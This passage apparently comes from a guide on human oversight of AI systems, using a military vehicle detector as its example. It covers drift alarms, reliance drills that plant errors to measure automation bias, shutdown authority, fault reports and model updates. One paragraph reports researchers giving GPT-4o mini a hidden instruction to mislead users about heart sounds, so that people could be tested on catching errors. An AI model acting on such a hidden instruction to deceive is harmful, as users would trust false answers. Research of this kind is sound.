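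The article also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that monitoring a detector's accuracy would not have caught. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

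There was a vehicle, so an audit of the detector would have counted this output as correct. Only a record linking each detection to what followed would show whether correct detections were leading to attacks on the wrong people. The Pentagon could keep such a record and compare strikes that used Maven with those that didn't.

### Setting alarms

Somebody has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. Suppose the headquarters monitors 20 signals every day, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing is wrong. That produces about 73 false alarms a year. If the detector drifts twice a year and the alarms catch it both times, 73 of 75 alarms are false. The staff will soon start to dismiss alarms without looking, a habit known as alarm fatigue, and may dismiss the two real ones as well.

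Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay real ones. For slow changes, it may be better to wait until a signal has crossed its threshold two days in a row, since chance crossings usually don't persist the way drift does. If the days were independent, this would cut the 73 false alarms to fewer than one a year, but bad weather can last a week, so the actual number would be higher. The rule would be wrong for sudden faults, such as an archive that stops sending photographs, because waiting a day only adds bad reports.

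The headquarters can test a threshold on last year's records before using it. Running the test on a period without known faults shows how many false alarms to expect, and mixing in extra night photographs shows how long it takes to detect a change. Suppose a loose threshold gives 12 false alarms a year and detects drift in 10 days, while a strict one gives 2 and takes 30 days. If each false alarm takes four hours to investigate, the loose threshold adds 40 hours of work a year. If drift adds six false boxes a day, the strict threshold lets through 120 more of them each time drift occurs. The headquarters should decide whether avoiding those false boxes is worth the extra hours.

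### Who should see which alarm

An alarm should go to someone who can act on it. An analyst who sees "PSI = 0.43" in the middle of a shift can't retest the detector and may not know what the number means.

| What has changed | Who should see it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs have arrived from the north | The analyst on shift and the integrator | The analyst marks the area as not seen, and the integrator repairs the connection |
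| The share of night photographs has tripled | The headquarters | Ask the developer for error rates at night, and tell analysts how to treat night photographs until they arrive |
| More boxes are falling below the 60% threshold | The headquarters and the developer | Audit the hidden boxes and look for a new type of lorry |
| An audit finds 15% of boxes false instead of 10% | The headquarters and the developer | The headquarters decides whether to restrict use, and the developer looks for the cause |
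| One analyst has accepted every box for a month | The shift leader | Recheck a sample of that analyst's boxes, and look at the workload |

If the photographs are secret, the developer may have no access to them. The headquarters then has to send totals, or a few examples it has cleared for release, and the contract should require the developer to examine them. The headquarters shouldn't leave all the monitoring to the developer, which has a commercial interest in finding that its product works.

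Operators need the conclusions drawn from these alarms, but not most of the alarms themselves. Once headquarters decides that the boxes on night photographs are unreliable, the analysts' screen should show a warning on every night photograph, along with what to do.

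## Testing whether operators notice errors

A warning on every night photograph helps only if the analysts act on it. The headquarters can't tell from its ordinary records whether they do, because it seldom learns which of the boxes they accepted were false. It can find out by deliberately adding errors and counting how many the analysts catch.

### The four outcomes

Whenever an analyst judges a box, one of four things happens.

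| | She accepts the box | She rejects the box |
|---|---|---|
| The box is false | A false report, and possibly automation bias | An error caught |
| The box is true | A correct report | A truck lost, and possibly algorithm aversion |

A test that uses only false boxes covers only the top row, so an analyst can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Adding true boxes and counting correct answers doesn't solve this. Suppose three analysts each judge 50 false boxes and 200 true ones.

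| Analyst | False boxes caught | True boxes wrongly rejected | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Examines every box | 35 | 20 | 86% |

The first analyst could have got her overall score without looking at a single photograph, yet it is only six points below the third analyst's. The test therefore has to report errors caught and correct outputs rejected separately.

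The table uses "possibly" because an analyst can accept a false box without relying too much on the detector, since a container under camouflage netting might fool anybody. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Measuring it therefore requires comparing how people perform with and without the AI. If the analysts recognise 42 of 50 containers in photographs without boxes, but only 35 of 50 similar ones when the detector has boxed them, the boxes have made them miss about seven containers they would otherwise have recognised.

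Errors of omission need the same comparison. Alberdi et al. (2009) point out that when software fails to highlight a target, even an experienced radar operator may miss it, though she would have found it unaided. Testers should therefore also remove the boxes from some of the truck analysts' photographs with known trucks, and compare how many of those trucks the analysts find with how many they find when the detector is off.

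### How a reliance drill works

Hunter and colleagues call a test with planted errors a "reliance drill". They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff to see who clicks. A drill for the truck detector might go as follows.

The headquarters should first choose errors that resemble the detector's real ones, such as a box around a container or a month-old photograph under today's date. The errors should vary in difficulty, because missing an obvious error is a stronger sign of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. For the daily summary, somebody could change one fact by hand. This is slower than having a language model plant the error, but it leaves no doubt about which statement is false. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated the use of a model by giving GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a hidden instruction to mislead the user. It answered a question about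 heart sounds incorrectly and gave a plausible explanation.

The integrator then mixes the errors into ordinary outputs without telling the analysts which outputs contain them, but only after someone has made sure that a missed error can't hurt anyone. Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk. For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, they suggest live drills in which the software blocks any email with a planted error, and doctors can suspend the drill for urgent matters. For military operators who watch for threats, they would allow drills only in a training environment, with long sessions to imitate the tedium of a real shift. They also rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, because misleading an operator there is always too dangerous.

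The truck analysts' reports can lead to air strikes, so their drill should also take place in a training room. Software could hold back a written report about a planted truck, but it couldn't retract what an analyst had already told someone by telephone.

After the session, the instructor scores each analyst's answers and reviews them with her, including the true boxes she rejected. Hunter and colleagues would start with a simple warning for people who miss errors and send them on a course only if they keep missing them. If many people miss the same error, they suggest changing the procedure or the system instead. The headquarters also has to label or delete the planted boxes afterwards, because they will otherwise distort its monitoring figures, and an analyst may remember a fictional truck as real.

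Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results, so their paper provides no evidence that drills reduce over-reliance. The drill they describe also tests only whether people reject bad advice. They recognise that users could become too sceptical and recommend discussing this after the drill, but a headquarters can measure it by including good outputs and scoring how people respond to them.

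### Scoring a drill

Suppose the analysts together caught 35 of 50 planted errors and wrongly rejected 20 of 200 good outputs. The catch rate H is 0.70 and the wrong-rejection rate F is 0.10. As before, z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and d′ measures skill:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81

A second measure, c, shows which way the analysts lean:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

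A positive c means that they lean towards accepting. If c were zero, they would miss false boxes at the same rate as they rejected true ones. With the same skill, they would then catch about 41 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 37 good outputs.

This may be reasonable. At these values, the analysts start to reject a box when what they see is about twice as likely to appear with a false box as with a true one (the ratio is e raised to the power d′ × c). In normal use nine boxes in ten are true, so the odds that such a box is false are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Rejecting it makes sense if a false report does at least four and a half times as much harm as a lost truck. If the headquarters thinks a false report is 20 times worse, the analysts are not cautious enough and should move to a c of about −0.44. They would then catch roughly 45 of the 50 errors but also reject about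 65 of the 200 good outputs.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 35 of the 50 caught, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%, and d′ could plausibly be from 1.4 to 2.2. If the headquarters wants its analysts to catch 80% of errors, this drill can't show whether they do. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 320 planted errors.

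Results are much less certain for one analyst than for the cell as a whole. If each of the six analysts sees about eight planted errors and one of them catches six, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 41% to 93%, so the drill shows very little about how well she notices errors.

The total can also hide which errors the analysts miss. If they caught 28 of 30 boxed containers but only 7 of 20 photographs with an old date, they would need little more practice with containers, and a larger date on the display might help them with the photographs more than another course would.

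### Deception, practice and easy errors

A drill deceives people who are trying to do their jobs. Hunter and colleagues warn that if any output could be a trick, staff may become anxious or turn to unmonitored AI tools. The headquarters can reduce the deception by telling analysts that drills happen and how it will use the scores, without revealing which outputs are planted. If an analyst could lose a promotion for missing an error, she has a reason to reject anything doubtful and to warn her colleagues about the drill.

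A worse risk of live drills is that people come to treat real errors as tests. If planted errors are kept out of live work, nobody can respond to an analyst who points out that a supposed military building has a playground by saying that it is probably a drill.

Analysts can also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. One may tell the next shift about the truck on the collapsed bridge, or notice that planted boxes have slightly thicker lines. Airports face a similar problem. Screeners rarely see bombs or guns in passengers' bags, so many airports use software that projects stored X-ray images of them onto images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this, partly to improve detection, and that it also helps to identify weak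 screeners. But the projected images sometimes contain visual flaws or show unrealistic situations, which could make the method less effective. A screener who notices a flaw at the edge of a projected gun gets credit for finding the gun, but a real gun would have no such flaw.

Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, because whoever plants them tends to choose cases that are clearly wrong. The best source of realistic errors is the detector's record of boxes that patrols or drones later proved false. The headquarters should draw them from a random audit, because using only the errors analysts reported would leave out the ones they missed, which are probably the hardest to notice.

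The audit also checks the drill. If analysts catch 70% of planted errors but the audit shows they caught only 40% of the system's own false boxes that month, the planted errors were too easy, or the analysts try harder when they know they are being tested.

### The West Point experiment

Evidence on how soldiers respond to wrong AI advice is scarce. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds for each identification. In most rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer.

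The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They had done the same task in 2022. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
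| Right advice rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages for wrong advice followed are low partly because they are shares of all the trials, including those with right advice. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

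The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected right advice, but those figures are hard to interpret. The advice seems to have been right in about half of the trials. If so, the cadets rejected right advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so the "rejections" probably include many people who had already given the right answer. This also weakens the finding that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Anyone running a similar test should separately count people who agreed with the advice from the start.

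If half the advice was wrong, it was no better than a coin toss, and someone who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. The experiment can therefore show who resists bad advice, but it is weaker evidence of who would make good use of an accurate system.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in military decisions and AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and someone who can tell the aircraft apart has less reason to change a correct answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Background in AI had no significant effect in the model, which is reason to doubt that knowing about AI made the difference.

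The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the researchers varied the description independently of whether the advice was right, so it didn't indicate which advice was correct. The cadets' response would be sensible if such descriptions are usually accurate, but it would mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

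Other differences between the groups make the comparison less certain. The surveys took place three years apart, during which people became more familiar with AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit may also behave differently from officers choosing targets.

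### The nine-country experiment

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each country. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score, then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

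A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so not every changed answer is automation bias. Few people scored near the top of the scale. The average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, so the 16% estimate depends heavily on a curve fitted to people who knew much less. If the pattern is real, a short general course on AI could make beginners more willing to follow wrong advice. A headquarters that runs such a course should test its analysts before and after.

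The nine-country results also suggest that people who are better at the task are less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This is another reason to keep the truck analysts in practice at reading photographs by hand.

### Accurate systems and rare errors

A useful system makes far fewer errors than the adviser in these experiments, which may make each error harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with an AI system often do worse than the system would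 alone, and attributes this to how people interact with highly reliable systems. One likely reason is the difficulty of staying alert, which Hawley described in Patriot crews and Gaube and colleagues expect in people who monitor AI.

The review compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so it doesn't show how much detection falls when a system improves from, say, 90% to 98%. An aid whose accuracy varies may keep people alert because they see it fail.

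Even if detection falls, the better system may let through fewer errors in normal conditions. The table compares two detectors using invented catch rates.

| Per 1,000 boxes | False boxes | Share the analysts catch | False boxes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, normal conditions | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Better detector, normal conditions | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Older detector, snow | 300 | 70% | 90 |
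| Better detector, snow | 300 | 40% | 180 |

The better detector is safer when it isn't snowing. In snow, both detectors make the same number of errors, but analysts used to the better one miss twice as many of them. Drills matter most for systems that rarely fail, because ordinary work gives operators little practice at noticing failures.

### How often to test

The truck detector draws about 20 false boxes a day, so the analysts see plenty of errors without a drill. If it improved until only one box in 1,000 was false, it would draw one false box every five days, and each of the six analysts would see one about once a month. Planting one error a day in live work would give them more practice, but five out of every six errors would then be planted, and an analyst who noticed a false box would usually be right to assume it was a test. Regular training sessions avoid this problem, though the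 analysts then know they are in a drill.

Analysts may also look harder than they would on an ordinary night if they notice that errors are common. In the scored drill, 50 of 250 outputs were wrong, which is 20%, or twice the detector's normal rate. Matching the normal rate would take 450 good outputs for every 50 planted errors. At a minute each, judging all 500 would take more than eight hours instead of about four, but the headquarters could divide the work among the analysts.

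When planted errors are very rare, it takes a long time to measure how often an operator notices them. In their example of doctors' emails, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in about one email in 1,000. A doctor who sends 40 emails a day would encounter one planted error every 25 working days and 50 in about five years. A hospital could measure a large group of doctors this way, but not an individual doctor.

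How often to repeat a drill depends on how small a decline the headquarters needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after. The analysts could judge 80 in a few sessions each quarter. Detecting a five-point fall would take far more than a cell of six could reasonably judge, so the headquarters would probably miss it. If the model, the display or much of the staff changes, the headquarters should repeat the drill before the next quarterly one, because the last result may no longer apply.

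### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for adequate human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test for compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether operators have been trained on its limits. Or the auditor could have operators monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they detect and correctly override.

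A checklist is cheap, but a benefits office could tick every item while its clerks accepted nearly every wrong fraud flag. A practical test would expose this, but it costs more and requires people who know how to run experiments. A result from one office may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such a test. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. When they wrote, European and international standards bodies were still working on the details.

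Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with practical tests, for example by running a practical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss an office that has a perfect checklist but inattentive clerks. It would be safer to require practical tests wherever a missed error could do serious harm, and to use checklists alone elsewhere.

A standard would then need numerical thresholds. Suppose a regulator wanted clerks to catch at least 80% of planted errors. An office that caught 40 of 50 would meet the target, but its true rate could be 70%. It would have to catch at least 46 to show, with the usual 95% interval, that its true rate was above 80%. The regulator would also have to limit wrong rejections, since an office could otherwise pass by rejecting every flag.

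A low score doesn't show that the clerks are to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can scapegoat the people who oversee a system. Suppose clerks with 20 seconds per claim catch 30% of wrong flags. The auditor could repeat the test with two minutes per claim. If the clerks then catch 70%, the office's time limit is the main problem, and more training will not fix it.

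## Stopping the system, reporting the fault and handing over again after an update

An analyst who suspects a fault has to act before anyone knows the cause. She can hold back one box, her shift leader can stop using the detector on some kinds of photograph, or somebody can switch it off altogether. Headquarters should decide in advance who may do each of these.

| Response | Who may decide | Evidence needed | Cost if there was no fault |
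|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back one box | Any analyst | A doubt she can put into words | One late or lost report |
| Ignore boxes on one kind of photograph | The shift leader | A condition outside the tested ones, or a cluster of errors | Some hours of searching by hand |
| Switch off the detector | The shift leader for the night, then the headquarters | Signs that any output may be wrong | Whole sectors that nobody searches |

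The threshold for suspending the boxes depends on the consequences of each mistake. Suppose that ignoring the boxes on night photographs means four extra hours of work, while leaving a real fault until morning means 40 hours of correcting reports. The shift leader should then suspend the boxes if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10%. If a false report could lead to an air strike, a much smaller chance should be enough.

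A cluster of errors can justify suspending the boxes without proving a fault. If one box in ten is normally false, six or more boxes out of 20 will be false by chance in about one shift in 90. But if the shift leader watches ten kinds of photograph, at least one kind will reach that number by chance in about one shift in nine. She can still suspend the boxes that night, because the next shift can reverse the decision, but she shouldn't announce that the detector is broken.

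The bar for stopping a system should be higher where stopping is itself dangerous. A Patriot crew that switches off during a missile attack may leave a base undefended. It helps if operators can stop only part of the system. On both Patriot and Aegis, a person can halt a single automatic engagement, as Kahn and colleagues note, and the rest of the system keeps running. If an integrator builds only one off switch, operators who doubt a single output must either accept it or shut down the whole system.

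Someone with the authority to stop the system also has to be available at night. If only the headquarters could switch off the truck detector and its duty officer took two hours to answer, about 17 more boxes would arrive in the meantime. Restarting can wait for the headquarters, since somebody first has to show that the fault is gone. The shift leader also has to trace the reports that analysts sent after the fault began, because switching off the detector doesn't withdraw them.

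### Working without the system

When the truck detector is out of use, analysts search the photographs by hand. If each photograph takes six minutes and the archive supplies 400 a night, the two analysts on shift can search 160 in eight hours, even if they do nothing else. Searching all 400 would take five analysts, and the cell has only six across all its shifts. The headquarters therefore needs a list of the sectors to search first, and the people who receive the reports need to know which sectors nobody has searched.

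The analysts must also still be able to do the work. Two studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, give some evidence on this. The AI used in colonoscopy marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, much as the detector draws boxes around trucks.

The first, a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards.

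*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so the rates below aren't directly comparable between countries.

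| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of this comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

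The two results may not conflict. In Poland, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload may explain the decline. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also used the AI for months rather than years, which may be too short a time to lose a skill.

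Studies of airline pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the plane was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. According to Werfelman (2015), they did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display.

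Manual control may not be safe either. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots on a manual landing approach and reported that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. The study compared short-haul and long-haul crews of different ranks at a single point in time, so it can't show how quickly any one pilot's skill declined.

If analysts' skills fade the way pilots' do, they may still recognise a truck but lose track of which fields they have searched or count the same convoy twice. Before they have to work without the detector, they should therefore practise planning and recording a whole search by hand, including dividing up the sectors, as well as judging single photographs.

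The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard an unexpected return to manual work can be. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's actions stalled the plane. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to human error and poor design, including a flurry of alerts that hid what was happening. They also report concern that automation had left pilots with too few chances to practise. When the truck detector shuts off, the screen should show the reason and what to do first.

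### What to put in a fault report

"The detector is seeing things again" tells the developer almost nothing. A useful report lets somebody else recreate the problem.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Photograph N-114, taken on 3 February |
| Output | Two boxes, scored 91% and 88%, in an empty field |
| Version | Detector 4.2, with the display threshold at 60% |
| Time | 02:40, first seen tonight |
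| Expected result | No boxes |
| Action taken | Held back both boxes and told the shift leader |

The software can fill in everything except the last two fields. It should also save the exact output, especially from a language model, which may give a different answer when asked again. The time matters even if the software records a version number, because the company hosting a model can change it without telling users. Bajaj classes these silent updates as a failure in their own right.

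Analysts should write a report if an error fits no known pattern, if several similar errors appear together, or if a mistake could do serious harm. They don't need to write one for each of the 20 false boxes they expect every day, because the software already records their rejections.

Whoever sorts the reports should first ask whether the fault could still be affecting live outputs. If it could, the shift leader needs to know at once, even if the cause is unknown. The sorter can then group the report with similar ones and run the same photograph through the same version. If the boxes reappear, the cause is probably in the photograph or the detector; otherwise, it is more likely to be in the display or the connection to the archive.

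### Reports that turn out to be wrong

Some faults that operators report are their own mistakes. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe software for training 911 call-takers at Nashville's emergency communications department. A language model played the caller, and the software then graded the trainee against the department's procedures. Over six months, 190 users took part in 1,120 sessions.

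Trainees could report a system error at any time. Quality-assurance staff compared the reports with recordings, activity logs and the software's reasons for the grade. In 28.24% of the reports, the evidence showed that the trainee had made the mistake. For example, one trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address. On the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or the cross-streets.

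Chen and Ma attribute these mistaken reports to stress, partly because trainees disputed their grades more often in harder scenarios. But the software also has more to grade in harder scenarios, and therefore more chances to be wrong. In a separate test on 1,244 real calls, about 4% to 6% of its assessments differed from those of experts.

The figure comes from one agency, and its trainees had a reason to blame the software because it was marking their work. The truck detector doesn't grade the analysts, so they may blame it wrongly less often. Even in Nashville, trainees were not at fault in more than 70% of reports, so a manager who assumed they were would usually have been wrong. If the headquarters received 100 reports in the same proportions and spent an hour on each, it would spend 28 hours on users' mistakes. That time would still be useful if the headquarters learned, for example,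 that several people confuse asking for an address with verifying it.

The wrongful prosecutions of British sub-postmasters show what can happen when an organisation believes its software over its users. Auditors examined the accounts from the Post Office's Horizon system, but according to Bajaj, the process treated Horizon's output as the truth. Checking a complaint against those accounts could only confirm Horizon's error.

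Nashville's reviewers had recordings of what the trainees had said. The headquarters needs the same kind of evidence from outside the detector, such as the original photograph or a drone flight, before it closes a report as a user's mistake. If there is none, it should mark the report "unexplained" and reopen it when a similar report arrives. Someone other than the developer should make this decision, because the developer has a commercial interest.

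### When a better version does more harm

An update made to fix a confirmed fault can move errors to places where operators no longer look. Suppose the detector labels 1,000 objects as "truck" or "not a truck", 400 of them at army depots. The old version made almost no errors at depots, so the analysts stopped checking its labels there. They check every label elsewhere and catch three-quarters of the errors.

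| | Old version | New version, analysts unaware | New version, analysts check depots too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at depots | 4 | 38 | 38 |
| Wrong labels elsewhere | 96 | 32 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong labels that reach a report | 28 | 46 | About 18 |

The new version makes 30% fewer errors, but 64% more errors reach a report. If somebody tells the analysts to check depots again, the number of errors that reach a report falls below its level before the update. At a minute per label, these checks add nearly seven hours of work per 1,000 objects, so headquarters should also tell the analysts where they can now check less.

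Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers used advice from an AI called Marvin to judge whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from Marvin, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they had the correct answer computed instead. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always erred on the same kind of object, such as blue squares, which the workers could learn to avoid.

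Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it moved the errors to other objects, they did worse than workers who had kept the old version. Their performance later stabilised as they learned the new pattern. The effect on the analysts may be smaller because they can look at the photograph, whereas the workers couldn't judge the objects themselves.

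Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the truck example, the old version got 900 labels right, and the new one gets at least 34 of those wrong, all at depots, so the score is at most 96%. Because that sounds harmless, the headquarters also needs a separate score for the places where analysts don't check. The score for depots is at most 91%.

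Compatibility scores for real updates can be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then another on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the second model got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. Few updates involve such a large increase in training data.

Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

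total penalty = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ is the weight given to the extra penalty. Bansal and colleagues found that a developer could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could make the new version less accurate. Keeping old habits valid is therefore not always worth it, particularly if analysts can learn new ones in an afternoon.

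### Updates to language models

Updates to language models can also break previously correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates to openly available models, covering about two years of releases. On one set of programming tasks, each update tested broke 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 answers that the old model had got right. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

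Sheng and Lu looked for signs of which answers an update was likely to break. The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assigned to the same text helped more often. No sign worked best for every task or every update. They tested small models and switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model had it, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

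They also tried sending risky questions back to the old model. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that host models don't usually provide, and works only while the old model is still running.

Fully reverting to the old version can also cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Another prompt caused more losses in nearly every model family. An analyst who is used to the new version therefore needs a warning before the headquarters reverses the update.

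### Whether users notice

Operators may not notice an update unless somebody tells them. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War using facial recognition. Each did eight searches, and the software sometimes switched between a model from 2017 and a better one from 2021. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one returned 20.

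The participants found 63% of the correct matches in the new model's results and 56% of those in the old model's. They were about equally likely to accept wrong matches with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the benefit minimal, but their measure leaves out correct matches that a model failed to retrieve. The new model retrieved more correct matches, so the true benefit was probably larger.

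They also gave ten regular users of a photo-identification website a button for switching between the two models and told them one was new. Most preferred the new model, but their explanations of how it worked contradicted each other. Some thought it was faster, although both models took the same time. Telling users only that a system has changed therefore leaves them to guess what changed.

According to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people often keep trusting a system after an update that makes it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. Hatherley notes that performance eventually recovers as people learn the new version, but that the mistakes they make while learning could be dangerous.

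### Two inadequate handovers

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. It sent the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers received no training, only an optional written summary. In April 2024 US regulators opened a new investigation, which also covered the update.

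Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help keep the plane stable and prevent a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and a third narrowly avoided a crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that pilots responded differently on the three flights. None of the responses matched what Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing therefore could not reliably predict what pilots would do from the fact that an override existed. It could have learned more by watching how ordinary crews reacted to the fault in a simulator, without warning them about it first.

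### Preparing operators for a new version

The headquarters can find many of an update's new errors by running both versions on the same photographs before it switches. In the example with 1,000 objects, the versions would disagree on 98 to 170. Because each label is either "truck" or "not a truck", every new error must be among those disagreements. Checking each object takes 16 minutes, including consulting an independent source, so checking the disagreements would take 26 to 45 hours, compared with 267 hours for all 1,000 objects.

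The integrator can then write a short notice listing where analysts should start checking and where they can check less. The notice should give specific instructions, such as "check every label at depots", because analysts can't act on a phrase like "improved accuracy". The analysts should practise on some of the disagreements before the new version goes live.

Not every change needs a full handover. A new confidence threshold may need only a one-line note on the analysts' page and a two-minute briefing at the start of a shift, while a new model needs fresh tests and practice. The following changes should trigger at least a partial handover.

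| Change | What operators need |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model, including one that a hosting company replaces | New error rates, the location of new errors, and practice on them |
| A return to an earlier version | The same, because they may have forgotten the old errors |
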